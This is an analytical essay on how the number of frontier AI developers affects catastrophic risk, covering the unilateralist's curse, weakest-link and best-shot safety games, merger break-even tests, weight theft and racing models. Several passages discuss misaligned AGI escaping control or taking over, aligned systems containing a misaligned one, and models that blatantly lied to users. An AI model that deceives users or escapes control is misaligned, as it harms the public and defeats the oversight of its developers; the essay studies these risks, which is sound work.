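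People who defer to the majority's decision can also start to adopt its opinion. Another commenter on the same LessWrong post summed up the remedy as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A group's combined judgment is valuable because its members reach their views separately. If they stop doing so, the next vote will contain less information.

In 2013, Bostrom and colleagues raised the further problem that the principle makes powerful groups better at cooperating. Their example is a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by withdrawing. The public is better off if each boss acts on his own judgment. If leading AI companies deferred to one another about what to release, outsiders might find it hard to tell whether the companies were being cautious or had agreed not to compete.

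### A release that four peers reject

AI developers have already faced a small version of this problem. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared misuse. Connor Leahy, a student, built a rough copy and planned to publish it. After hearing objections, he decided not to, explaining in an *Addendum* that someone might use even a flawed copy as a shortcut to a stronger model. That August, two master's students released their own copy. In *OpenGPT-2* they argued that many other people could do the same, and that such models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text. OpenAI published the full model in November, after others had released larger ones.

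The students' point that many people could copy GPT-2 is a poor reason to publish. If someone else is going to publish anyway, one's choice makes little difference. It matters a great deal only if nobody else would publish, and then one should ask why they wouldn't. The students' other point, about countering fake text, was a better reason, and since GPT-2 now looks harmless, they were probably right to think that release was safe. Leahy followed the principle more closely, but his restraint delayed the release of a copy by a few months at most.

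Suppose five developers could each publish the weights of a similar, much more capable model. Four think this is too dangerous, and the fifth estimates its value at +1. Under the assumptions of the paper's example, the expected value is +0.5 based on the fifth developer's evidence alone. But if the other four each independently reached a negative estimate, the expected value falls to about −0.54. The fifth developer should then publish only if its own estimate was above 3.3, so at +1 it should hold back.

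This result depends heavily on the four peers having judged independently. If they all relied on the same outside evaluation, their refusals amount to one piece of evidence, and the expected value stays just above zero, at +0.06. A company that sells access to its model also has a commercial reason to keep the weights private, so its refusal may be weak evidence of danger. And if each peer was judging its own model, the fifth developer may know something about its own safeguards that the others don't. It should therefore ask the peers for their reasons before it counts their refusals. A single specific failure that a peer has found, and that the developer can test for, could be stronger evidence than all four refusals.

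There is also a reason to give the refusals extra weight. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who judged the step too dangerous and never developed the ability to take it. An organisation that decided years ago not to build such models isn't among the five. The four that refused had been willing to build the model, so they were probably already more optimistic than most.

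A developer may correctly conclude that it shouldn't publish a model and still publish it. A private gain worth 1 on the same scale would turn an expected value of −0.54 into +0.46. Because its rivals have refused to publish, the developer can't claim that waiting would lose it ground. But their refusals would also leave it the whole market for such a model, so the reward is greatest when the evidence against publishing is strongest. Its managers will find it easy to believe that their peers held back for purely commercial reasons. The principle of conformity can't solve this problem, because it applies only to agents acting for the common good. Restraining the others would require changing their incentives.

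## Weakest link, total effort and best shot

A developer's incentive to be careful depends on how much its care achieves, which depends on what the others do. If attackers can use whichever model has the poorest safeguards, extra care by any other developer stops no attacks. But if a single discovery makes every model safer, one developer's work can protect everybody. Economists who study public goods distinguish three ways that separate efforts combine into a common level of safety.

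Under the weakest-link rule, the safety of all equals the lowest level that any one party provides. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this in 1983 with a story about a low-lying island called Anarchia, where a network of connected dykes keeps out the sea. Each citizen decides privately how strong a dyke to build on their own land, but the whole island floods if the weakest dyke breaks. *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013) retells the story.

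Under the total-effort rule, safety depends on the sum of what the parties provide, and under the best-shot rule it equals the highest level any one of them provides. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies these two rules and the weakest-link rule to computer systems, and illustrates them with a city's defences. If the strength of a wall depends on its builders' combined work, the total-effort rule holds. If the wall varies in height and the enemy can climb over the lowest point, the weakest-link rule holds. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the best-shot rule holds. Varian adds that many real systems are mixtures of these.

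### Why people shirk less on the island

Hirshleifer argued that the weakest-link rule should produce the best behaviour of the three, even though one lazy neighbour can ruin everyone's work. Under total effort, a landowner can slack and leave the others to make up the difference, and under best shot, everyone but one person can do nothing. On Anarchia nobody can make up for a low dyke, so a landowner who slacks floods their own house. A landowner's work on a dyke is wasted only if someone else's dyke is lower.

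In Varian's model, each agent gains v if the system works and pays c for each unit of effort x. The agent's payoff is

P(F) × v − c × x

where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts, depending on the rule, and P(F) is the probability that the system works. Each agent adds effort until a little more would cost it more than it gains.

Suppose ten identical developers each value a safe outcome at 10 and pay 1 per unit of effort. Let the chance of failure be e^(−F), so that each unit of F cuts it by nearly two thirds. The marginal value of F to each developer is then 10 times the current chance of failure. Under total effort, the developers stop when that chance has fallen to 10%, because 10 × 10% = 1, the cost of a unit. But effort by any one of them benefits all ten, so the group would do best to continue until the chance of failure was 1%.

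Under the weakest-link rule, raising the lowest level by one unit takes a unit of effort from every developer. The group gets ten times the benefit that one developer does, but it also puts in ten times the effort, and it does best at a 10% chance of failure. Each developer would choose the same level if it trusted the others to match it. Varian proves that the group's best level and the individual's coincide for any number of identical agents. So the weakest-link rule removes the gap between private and common interest, but it doesn't make the island safer than it would be under the total-effort rule, and safety takes more effort because every developer has to contribute.

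### Pairs and crowds

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory under all three rules. It predicted the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. The results strongly confirmed the predictions when subjects contributed in turn, but when subjects made simultaneous sealed bids, they made only partial progress toward what the theory recommends.

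Varian's model suggests why taking turns helps under the weakest-link rule. The second player will match the first player's effort, up to the level the second wants anyway, so the first can safely aim that high. Under total effort, the first player can instead contribute nothing and leave the work to the second.

According to Cartwright and colleagues, Hirshleifer's prediction held in games with two players and did fairly well with three, but usually failed with more. The best-known failures are in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Crawford (1991) describes the experiments in detail in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. Students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the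 group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each student therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while another chose 1 earned only $0.10. The students couldn't talk, and after each round they normally learned only what the lowest effort had been.

In groups of 14 to 16, the students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% had dropped to the lowest effort. When the experimenters then made effort free, 84% immediately chose 7, the highest level, and 96% did so by the fifth round. The students evidently understood the game. When effort cost money again, 84% had dropped to the lowest level within five rounds.

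Students from the same groups behaved differently in pairs. When they kept the same partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When they got a new partner each round, their choices drifted without a clear trend. A small group therefore wasn't enough on its own, and the chance to build trust with a partner also seems to have mattered.

With these payoffs, larger groups require more confidence in each member. Compared with choosing 1, choosing 7 gains 60 cents if everyone else chooses 7 and loses 60 cents if anyone chooses 1. A student who expects only those two choices should pick 7 if there is at least an even chance that all the others will. The student therefore needs to be 50% confident in a single partner, but 95% confident in each of fifteen others who choose independently. If the eight AI companies counted earlier faced the same payoffs, each would need to be 91% confident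 in each of the other seven.

Large groups don't always fall to the lowest effort level. In a companion experiment, the payoff depended on the group's median effort, which one person can hardly change. Groups of nine settled at whatever the median was in the first round, which could be well short of the best outcome.

Theory alone can't determine where a weakest-link group will end up. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, show that any common level of contribution from zero up to the level the least willing party prefers is stable, because nobody gains by departing from it alone. Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the highest of these levels, since everyone prefers it. Cornes and Hartley note that experiments haven't supported this.

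The students lacked most of the ways companies have of building trust. Cartwright and colleagues cite experiments in which groups did better after talking beforehand, or after a temporary increase in the rewards for coordinating. In their own experiment, one player in each group of four chose first, in public. In some groups the others followed a leader's high choice and the group did well, but most groups stayed low, which Cartwright and colleagues attribute more to the leaders than to the followers. A frontier developer that announces strict safeguards in the hope that others will copy them is trying much the same thing, but it has to persuade more than three others.

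### Unequal developers and other people's losses

Every student in these experiments faced the same payoffs. Varian shows that when the parties differ, the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of effort under the weakest-link rule. Suppose one of the ten developers in the earlier example values a safe outcome at 2 instead of 10. It stops adding effort when the chance of failure falls to 50%, and the others have no reason to do more than match it. The combined payoff of all ten would be highest if the chance of failure were about 11%.

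Varian also finds that if agents' costs vary, adding agents makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom care is very expensive. The unilateralist's curse also arises because larger groups are more likely to include an outlier. But adding identical agents has no effect in Varian's model, provided they trust each other. The danger in that model comes from differences between developers, which a common standard might reduce without reducing the number of developers.

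AI developers seem to differ a good deal. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, one company each from the United States, China and Europe. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (a C+), while xAI scored 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.47, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The scores cover governance and openness as well as technical work, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

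The theory also doesn't easily explain the spread among developers. If developers cared only about the common level of safety, and the weakest link determined it, the careful ones would have cut their spending to match the least careful. Since they haven't, they must get something else from their own safeguards, such as fewer lawsuits, customers who trust them or a clear conscience. Many harms also fall mainly on the users of the model that causes them, so the weakest-link rule may not cover everything.

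Hirshleifer's landowners also differ from AI companies because they live behind their own dykes. An AI company that causes a disaster loses its business, but everyone else may lose far more. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, observe that a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but can't capture all their benefits. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two competing firms that lose only their future profits in a disaster. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted society's losses.

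The effect can be large. Suppose that the ten identical developers from the earlier example together value a safe outcome at 100, and that outsiders would lose another 900 from a failure. Even under the weakest-link rule, the best chance of failure for everybody is now 1%, but the developers still stop at 10%. The public would bear ten times the risk it should, even though the developers trust one another perfectly and none of them is shirking toward the others.

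The law could close part of this gap, and Varian finds that the right kind of liability depends on the rule. Under total effort, a court need only fine the party that could most cheaply have prevented the failure, by the amount the others lost. Under weakest link, a court should set a level of due care and charge only those who fell below it, because making parties pay for failures however careful they were doesn't generally work. Everyone then has a reason to meet the standard if the others do, and can use it to predict which of the many stable levels to expect. Liability would work poorly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay damages larger than its assets.

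### Matching rules to AI risks

Blomquist and colleagues apply the three rules to AI safety as a whole. Their weakest-link case is unsafe development in any one country, which they compare to a disease that emerges in one place and crosses borders. For combined effort they suggest shared standards for assessing safety, and for best shot a breakthrough in proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended. The rules fit more closely when applied to particular risks and tasks:

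| Risk or task | Rule | What sets the level of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by attackers who can pick any model | Weakest link | The capable model with the poorest safeguards |
| Everyday harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice | Total effort | Every developer's safeguards, in proportion to its users |
| Discovery of a safety method that others can copy | Best shot | The most successful research team |

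The first row applies only if attackers switch to the least protected model, which is an empirical question. It also covers only models capable enough for the attack in question, so it excludes a badly protected model that can't help anyone build a weapon.

The third row covers only the discovery of a safety method, which protects people only once developers use it. If attackers can choose among models, adoption follows the weakest-link rule, and even an excellent method may do little to prevent misuse when one developer ignores it. The discoverer might also keep the method secret. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety research often makes models more capable as well, which gives companies and governments a reason not to share it.

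A pause in building more powerful systems is another weakest-link case, since any one developer can spoil it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm has advanced beyond what safety research can handle. They find that both racing and restraint can be stable at intermediate levels of risk, much as both high and low dykes can be stable on Anarchia.

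Some AI risks follow none of the three rules. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each developer divides its computing power between safety and performance. In one version, only the winner can cause a disaster. A careless developer then endangers everyone in proportion to its chance of winning, so one far behind the leaders adds little risk.

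### A break-even test for merging

Suppose three developers have safety levels of 9, 8 and 3 on a common scale, and someone proposes merging them into one project. Under the weakest-link rule, the world's current safety level is 3, so the merger helps if the merged project's level is above 3. Under the best-shot rule, the current level is 9, so the merger helps only if the merged project's level is above 9.

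Total effort takes one more step. The three levels add up to 20. If the developers have equal numbers of users and the merged project serves them all, it provides its own level three times over, so it must exceed 20 ÷ 3, or about 6.7, the average of the three. The test changes if only the two careful developers merge and the third stays out:

| Rule | Level needed if all three merge | Level needed if only 9 and 8 merge |
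|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Above 3 | No level helps |
| Total effort | Above 6.7 | Above 8.5 |
| Best shot | Above 9 | Above 9 |

The case for merging is therefore strongest for misuse, but only if the merger includes the least careful developer. That developer may well be the hardest to bring in, especially if it is in a rival country. If it stays out, protection against misuse stays at its level, however careful the merged project is. If a fourth developer later appears with a level of 2, the world is worse protected against misuse than before the merger.

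The effect of a merger depends largely on whose habits the merged project adopts. If the most careful team takes charge and keeps its level of 9, the merger helps a great deal under weakest link, somewhat under total effort and not at all under best shot. If the three teams' habits average out to 6.7, everyday harms stay the same and the best research gets worse. If commercial pressure lowers the project's level to 3, protection against misuse is no better than when the teams were separate, and both everyday harms and the best research get worse.

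The total-effort figure also depends on how many people use each model. If the developers have 50%, 40% and 10% of users, in that order, the break-even level rises from 6.7 to 8, because the careless developer affects few people. The same arithmetic applies to Jensen and colleagues' race, with chances of winning in place of shares of users. The total-effort rule also requires a scale on which the step from 3 to 4 prevents as much harm as the step from 8 to 9, while the weakest-link and best-shot rules require only a ranking.

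Many risks probably lie between the three rules. Cornes and Hartley analyse "weaker-link" rules, under which low contributions count for more than high ones but don't determine the outcome alone. Such rules may describe misuse better than the pure weakest-link rule, since some attackers will use whatever model they already know. Under one such rule, the harmonic mean, the three developers would break even at 5.3. The corresponding "better-shot" rules give more weight to high contributions.

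The test treats the level of research as fixed, which understates the benefit of separate teams. If three teams pursue different ideas and each has a 30% chance of finding a needed safety method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%. A merged project would have to beat that with the same people. It might, because the researchers could share results and stop duplicating work, but it might also put everyone on its director's preferred idea.

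However, merging also changes incentives, and holding levels fixed hides this. The ten developers in the earlier example stopped at a 10% chance of failure because each had only 10 at stake. A single owner of all ten businesses would have 100 at stake and one model to protect, and would keep reducing the chance of failure until it reached 1%. This improvement comes from having one model to guard instead of ten. Under total effort it would come from ending free riding, but under weakest link there was none to end. Merging the landowners of Anarchia would bring no such saving, because the coast would be as long as before. The merged developer would still ignore outsiders' losses, and on the earlier figures the chance of failure that is best for everyone would now be 0.1%.

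## Repeated independent risks

Ten developers may be more dangerous than one, even if they are all equally careful and agree about everything, because any of them might build a system that goes wrong. A reader made this argument in reply to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), in which the research organisation Forethought considers a merger of Western (mostly American) AGI projects and finds its merits very unclear. The reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn, an image Nick Bostrom had used for inventions in general. Some balls are aligned systems, which act as their developers intend, and others are misaligned. Each project draws at least one ball, and one misaligned ball may be enough for a catastrophe, so the reader wanted as few draws as possible.

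Repeated independent risks can arise without any disagreement or error, which distinguishes them from the unilateralist's curse. In the curse, a second agent taking the same step changes nothing, but here each new project brings a new risk. Suppose every developer correctly believes that its own project carries a 5% risk, and that one AGI would be worth that risk. Any of them would be right to go ahead if it were the only one. But if most of the benefits come with the first good system, a second project adds nearly as much risk as the first and much less benefit. Pooling their estimates wouldn't help the developers, because their estimates are already the same, so they would have to agree on who builds.

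### What a merged project has to beat

If each of n projects carries an independent risk p, the chance that at least one goes wrong is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each project carries an independent risk of 5%, a figure used only for illustration, the combined risk is 23% for five projects, 34% for the eight companies counted earlier, and 40% for ten projects. Considering only this effect, merging five projects makes the world safer as long as the merged project's own risk stays below 23%, which is more than four times the risk of any one of the five.

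Some published estimates are of a similar order. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites estimates of the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (10–25%), and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (20%). These figures cover AI as a whole. If all of the risk came from five independent, equally risky projects, a total of 20% would mean about 4.4% for each. The case for merging depends on whether the risk divides up like this, which the estimates don't show.

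### Shared methods and shared failures

Developers train similar models on similar data with similar methods. If a flaw in a common method accounted for all of each project's 5% risk, all five projects would fail together or not at all, and merging them would not reduce the risk. If it accounted for half, the chance that at least one project fails would be 14% with five projects and 25% with ten.

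Uncertainty about how hard alignment is has the same effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that current methods always work and a 10% chance that they fail half the time. Each project still has a 5% risk of failure, but the chance that at least one of five fails is only 9.7%, because most of the uncertainty is about how hard alignment is, which is the same for all of them.

Models from different companies make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture may all have contributed. But some correlation was inevitable, because an event that surprises every competent forecaster makes them all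 wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that such measurements depend on how the researcher expects independent models to behave.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more telling test, which is whether two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that models from different providers do this more often than chance would predict, so counting providers may overstate how diverse the models are. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same problem in AI-written software. In one experiment, five coding agents running on 23 models wrote 48 programs from one specification, and the programs had substantial failures in common. The paper also cites evidence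 that errors become more correlated as models become more capable, which would make independence an especially poor assumption for AGI.

These are studies of wrong answers and faulty programs, and a system escaping control may be a different kind of failure. Still, they suggest that 23% is closer to an upper limit for five projects than to a best guess.

### Counting draws

Merging organisations reduces the number of independent risks only if it reduces the number of dangerous systems or the time they spend in use. Google alone released four models in seven weeks. A merged project that trained ten models in succession, each with an independent 5% risk, would face the same combined risk, about 40%, as ten projects that trained one each.

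*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) measures risk over time instead of per draw. It uses a hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The longer a model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. A slow merged project could therefore be riskier than fast separate ones. If it took two years to reach a capability level that the separate projects would reach in one, it would have to cut their combined monthly hazard by more than half to be safer.

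Small permitted risks accumulate too. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could argue that everything it wants to deploy, including the models, the surrounding software and the staff, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe during a set period, and gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable limit. If eight developers each ran that risk every quarter, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 3% a year and 27% over ten years. The paper counts events that kill thousands as catastrophes and recommends stricter limits for worse ones. Even so, a regulator couldn't tell whether a limit was strict enough without knowing how many systems it would apply to.

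Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that even if the first AGI is safe, a later, more powerful one might be misaligned. They also think some risks may be anti-correlated. For example, if takeover by a misaligned AGI turned out to be unrealistic, catastrophic misuse might become more likely, presumably because people with bad intentions could rely on the system to obey them.

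Later projects can, however, learn from earlier ones' near misses. If the first project had a 5% risk and each later one had half the risk of the one before it, five projects would have a combined risk of 9.4%, and the total would stay below 10% however many followed. The reader who proposed the urn wanted something like this, with developers inspecting each system carefully and using the aligned ones for safety research before anyone built another. But that requires projects to take turns and disclose what went wrong, and today's frontier developers work at the same time. A single project could learn from its own near misses without publishing them, but outsiders might then never hear of them.

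### Whether one bad system is enough

The formula assumes that one bad system causes a catastrophe however many good ones exist. The reader defended this assumption by claiming that attack is easier than defence, so a force trying to destroy humanity would beat an equally well-equipped force trying to protect it. The reader argued that people die easily, that threatening a small number of them might be enough to gain control, and that engineered pandemics seem to favour the attacker. The reader also noted that assassins have killed 8% of American presidents in office.

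The presidents are a weak example, because each time the vice-president took over and the government survived. The reader also guessed that the average terrorist attempt kills between 0.5 and 10 people, which suggests that doing some harm is far easier than doing it on the scale the argument requires. The reader answered that attackers as capable as AGI would do much more harm. Pandemics are a better example, since a pathogen spreads by itself.

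One of the paper's authors replied that a misaligned system is more worrying on its own than among powerful aligned ones. Whether several projects are safer than one depends on how often aligned systems can contain a misaligned one. With five independent projects at 5% risk each, the chance of exactly one misaligned system is 20.4%, and the chance of two or more is 2.3%. Five projects would be safer than a single project with a 5% risk if the aligned systems could always contain one misaligned system, but more than four times as dangerous if they never could. The risks are equal if containment succeeds about 87% of the time, assuming that two or more misaligned systems always cause a catastrophe.

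Shared methods reduce the chance that at least one project goes wrong, but they also make it more likely that several go wrong together. If all five projects had the same flaw, no good system would be left to contain the flawed ones.

### Whether one good project is enough

The paper's other author argued that one good project might save the rest, which is the best-shot rule. That project could find a reliable way to align very capable systems and share it, or publish hard evidence that standard training produces AIs that seek power. The author preferred five projects, two of which had solved alignment, to one project with a 40% chance of solving it. If five projects each had an independent 40% chance, there would be a 92% chance that at least one succeeded, but only a 1% chance that all five did. Five projects are therefore much better than one if a solution spreads, but much worse if every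 project has to find its own.

The reader doubted that a solution would spread, because a company that shared it would give valuable intellectual property to its competitors. Companies had so far shared little safety research relevant to their products. Hard evidence of danger might also change little unless a government then stopped the other projects, and the reader regarded that as centralisation anyway.

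The author answered that customers would prefer an aligned AI to a misaligned one, so a company that could prove its system was aligned would gain an advantage. The reader thought fewer than 500 people could check such a proof, and the author replied that everyone else could defer to a regulator. In 2025 the reader added that many customers, including the reader, had switched to more capable models even though those models blatantly lied. By then the author had become more worried about racing, and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

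The summer of 2026 was a partial test, because the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed gave their competitors evidence of danger. The companies may have improved their safeguards in response, but there was no lasting halt, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models that November.

### What a third developer adds

Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in *Marginal risk is BS* that each additional frontier system is "one more chance to mess it up". There are three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts, so Krueger reasoned that the risk from one developer should still be a tenth to a third of the total.

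A commenter replied with a counterexample in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone, and each has only a 10% chance of aligning it well enough. The first to succeed decides the outcome, because an aligned superintelligence would prevent misaligned ones from arising later. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and the first superintelligence has a 90% chance of being misaligned, so the overall risk is 89.3%. With two developers, the risk is 90% of 96%, or 86.4%, so the third developer adds only 2.9 percentage points.

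Krueger agreed that the original estimate was too naive, and noted that it is more accurate when the risk is smaller. The example depends on two assumptions, that only the first system matters and that almost every system is misaligned. Changing them gives very different results:

| Developers | 90% misaligned, first system decides | 90% misaligned, any bad system is enough | 5% misaligned, first system decides | 5% misaligned, any bad system is enough |
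|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 86.4% | 92.2% | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 5.0% | 11.5% |

When only the first system matters, adding developers raises the risk only by making it more likely that someone builds a system at all, which is already 96% likely with two developers. When any bad system is enough to cause harm and few systems are bad, the total risk rises almost in proportion to the number of developers, as Krueger expected. When nearly all systems are bad, the risk is already so high that more developers can add little to it.

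The example makes merging look more useful than it would be. Going from three developers to one lowers the risk from 89% to 72%, but only because a lone developer fails to build superintelligence 20% of the time. A merged project with the staff and computers of all three would probably be about as likely to build it as at least one of the three working separately. Merging would then barely lower the risk unless it also improved the odds of alignment.

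### Stealing weights from one project or three

The reader applied the same arithmetic to theft. If thieves have a 50% chance of stealing the weights of one merged project, and the same chance against each of three separate projects, they have an 87.5% chance of stealing from at least one of the three. Dividing their effort might lower the chance to 33% for each project, but the chance of at least one theft would still be 70%. To match the merged project, each of the three would need to limit its risk to about 21%. As with misalignment, the combined risk would be lower if the projects' defences tended to fail together, for instance because all three used the same vulnerable software.

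Forethought agrees that a merger would strengthen security if nothing else changed, since there would be fewer security systems to break into and more resources for protecting them. But a single project might provoke more serious attacks, and provoke them before its defences were ready. Some of its risk of a breach would also grow with the number of staff and buildings. One Forethought author gave the example of a government replacing three labs of 100 employees each with a project of 1,000.

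One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Should there be just one Western AGI project*, objected that the fair comparison holds total resources fixed, and that a merger would then probably reduce exposure because the defenders would have one set of software libraries to check instead of three. Another argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, which is true if the models are similar and the thieves know which is worst protected. The author replied that the important question is whether each project's security is good enough, and expected that the US government could protect two to five projects to a high standard.

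Current security is far from that standard. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies can't prevent theft by states, and that people generally place them at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means withstanding top-priority operations by well-resourced states. If a state has a 95% chance of stealing from any one project, its chance of stealing from at least one of three is 99.99%, which is hardly different. The increase matters much more for thieves with a 5% chance against each project, whose chance would rise to 14%. Forethought similarly thinks a merger is more likely to keep weights from less capable thieves than from China, because China has the resources for a serious attack and would have a stronger motive to steal from a single American project.

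## Competition and the least careful rival

A developer may cut its safeguards even when it knows exactly how dangerous its next system is and all its rivals agree, because safety work takes time that a rival could use to overtake it. The unilateralist's curse comes from misjudging whether a step is worth taking, so developers can reduce it by sharing what they know. In a race, there may be no misjudgment to correct, and knowing more about one another can even make developers less careful.

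### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level determines the risk for everyone. If it is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory somewhere in between, and the more the teams dislike losing to one another, the lower that value is.

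Suppose everyone knows the leading team is 0.3 ahead in capability, and each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The runner-up then has nothing to lose by dropping all its precautions. To stay in front, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If each team instead values a rival's safe victory at half its own, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. The runner-up could then win only by setting its own safety level below 0.3, which would give it a less than 30% chance of a safe victory. It prefers the leader's 60% chance, which it values at 0.3.

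In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the value a team loses by coming second (0.5 in the last example), up to a maximum of 1. Adding teams doesn't change this rule, but it shrinks the lead, because the second-best of many teams is likely to be close behind the best. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is 0.33 with two teams, 0.17 with five and 0.11 with eight. The chance of disaster rises accordingly:

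| Teams | Losing is as bad as disaster | A rival's safe victory is worth half | Losing is as bad as disaster, but capabilities range from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% | 23% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 45% |
| 8 | 89% | 78% | 59% |

More teams mean more risk in every column, but risk also depends on how much the teams differ in capability and how much they mind losing. Eight teams with very different capabilities are safer than two evenly matched ones that dread losing. One exception to the effect of team numbers occurs when teams know only their own capability and hardly mind losing. A few extra teams can then lower the risk slightly, because the winner is likely to be more capable and has more room to take precautions.

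Information about rivals can make the race more dangerous. Two teams that dread losing face a 50% chance of disaster if neither knows its own capability or its rival's, and a 67% chance if each knows both. The public rankings that now appear within days of each new AI model may therefore do some harm.

In this model, any team can make its system completely safe if it takes enough time, so a single team would face no risk. This makes the model a weaker argument for consolidation than it seems. A real merged project might not know how to make its system safe, however long it waited. And if one serious competitor stayed outside the merger, the two would still be racing.

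### A disaster that drops out of the decision

One might expect a sufficiently terrible disaster to frighten everyone into waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that it wouldn't, if the disaster would hit the loser of the race as hard as the winner. Two players each decide when to deploy an AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both players lose D. When the runner-up gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

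Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: −(1 − π)D

The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, the prize is 100 and a disaster would cost each player 1,000. Deploying first is worth −130 on average, while coming second is worth −200. Each player therefore wants to be first, even though it expects a loss. The paper calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from 12.5 to 262.5. If a disaster cost each player 2,000, the region would extend to 512.5, so a worse disaster makes reckless deployment rational for a wider range of prizes.

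The paper considers two ways to close the region. A regulator could make the first player forfeit money for deploying a system without a safety certificate, but a full deterrent would be twice D, which nobody could pay. The players could instead agree to share the prize, and in the example the runner-up would need about 49% of it. Monitoring helps while both players are far from AGI, since each can see that it has time. Near the end it may backfire, because a player that sees its rival about to deploy may rush to deploy an unsafe system first.

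The result assumes that somebody will deploy, so the alternative to deploying is coming second. If the rival might hold back too, the disaster no longer cancels out of the comparison. With the numbers above, a player that holds back loses 200 if its rival deploys and nothing if it doesn't. Deploying, at −130, is better only if the player is more than 65% sure that its rival will deploy. If a disaster meant a loss of 2,000, the player would need to be more than 82.5% sure, so a worse disaster does encourage restraint. The paper justifies its assumption on the grounds that the model describes a race already under way. It cites a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose beforehand whether to cooperate, and cooperation can last if the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first.

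The paper also predicts that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of extinction, won't slow the race. The events of summer 2026 only partly support this. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman called the Hugging Face breach the first he had felt "viscerally", and later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. But OpenAI's pause in training didn't last, and the breach was tiny compared with the disasters in the model.

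### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

Several companies describe a similar choice in their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that different capabilities call for. They describe it in terms of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. The baseline can be a world without AI, an earlier year's models, or whatever competitors have already released. If the baseline is competitors' models, a careless competitor makes everyone else's models look less dangerous.

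In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the London nonprofit GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations that had published such frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors.

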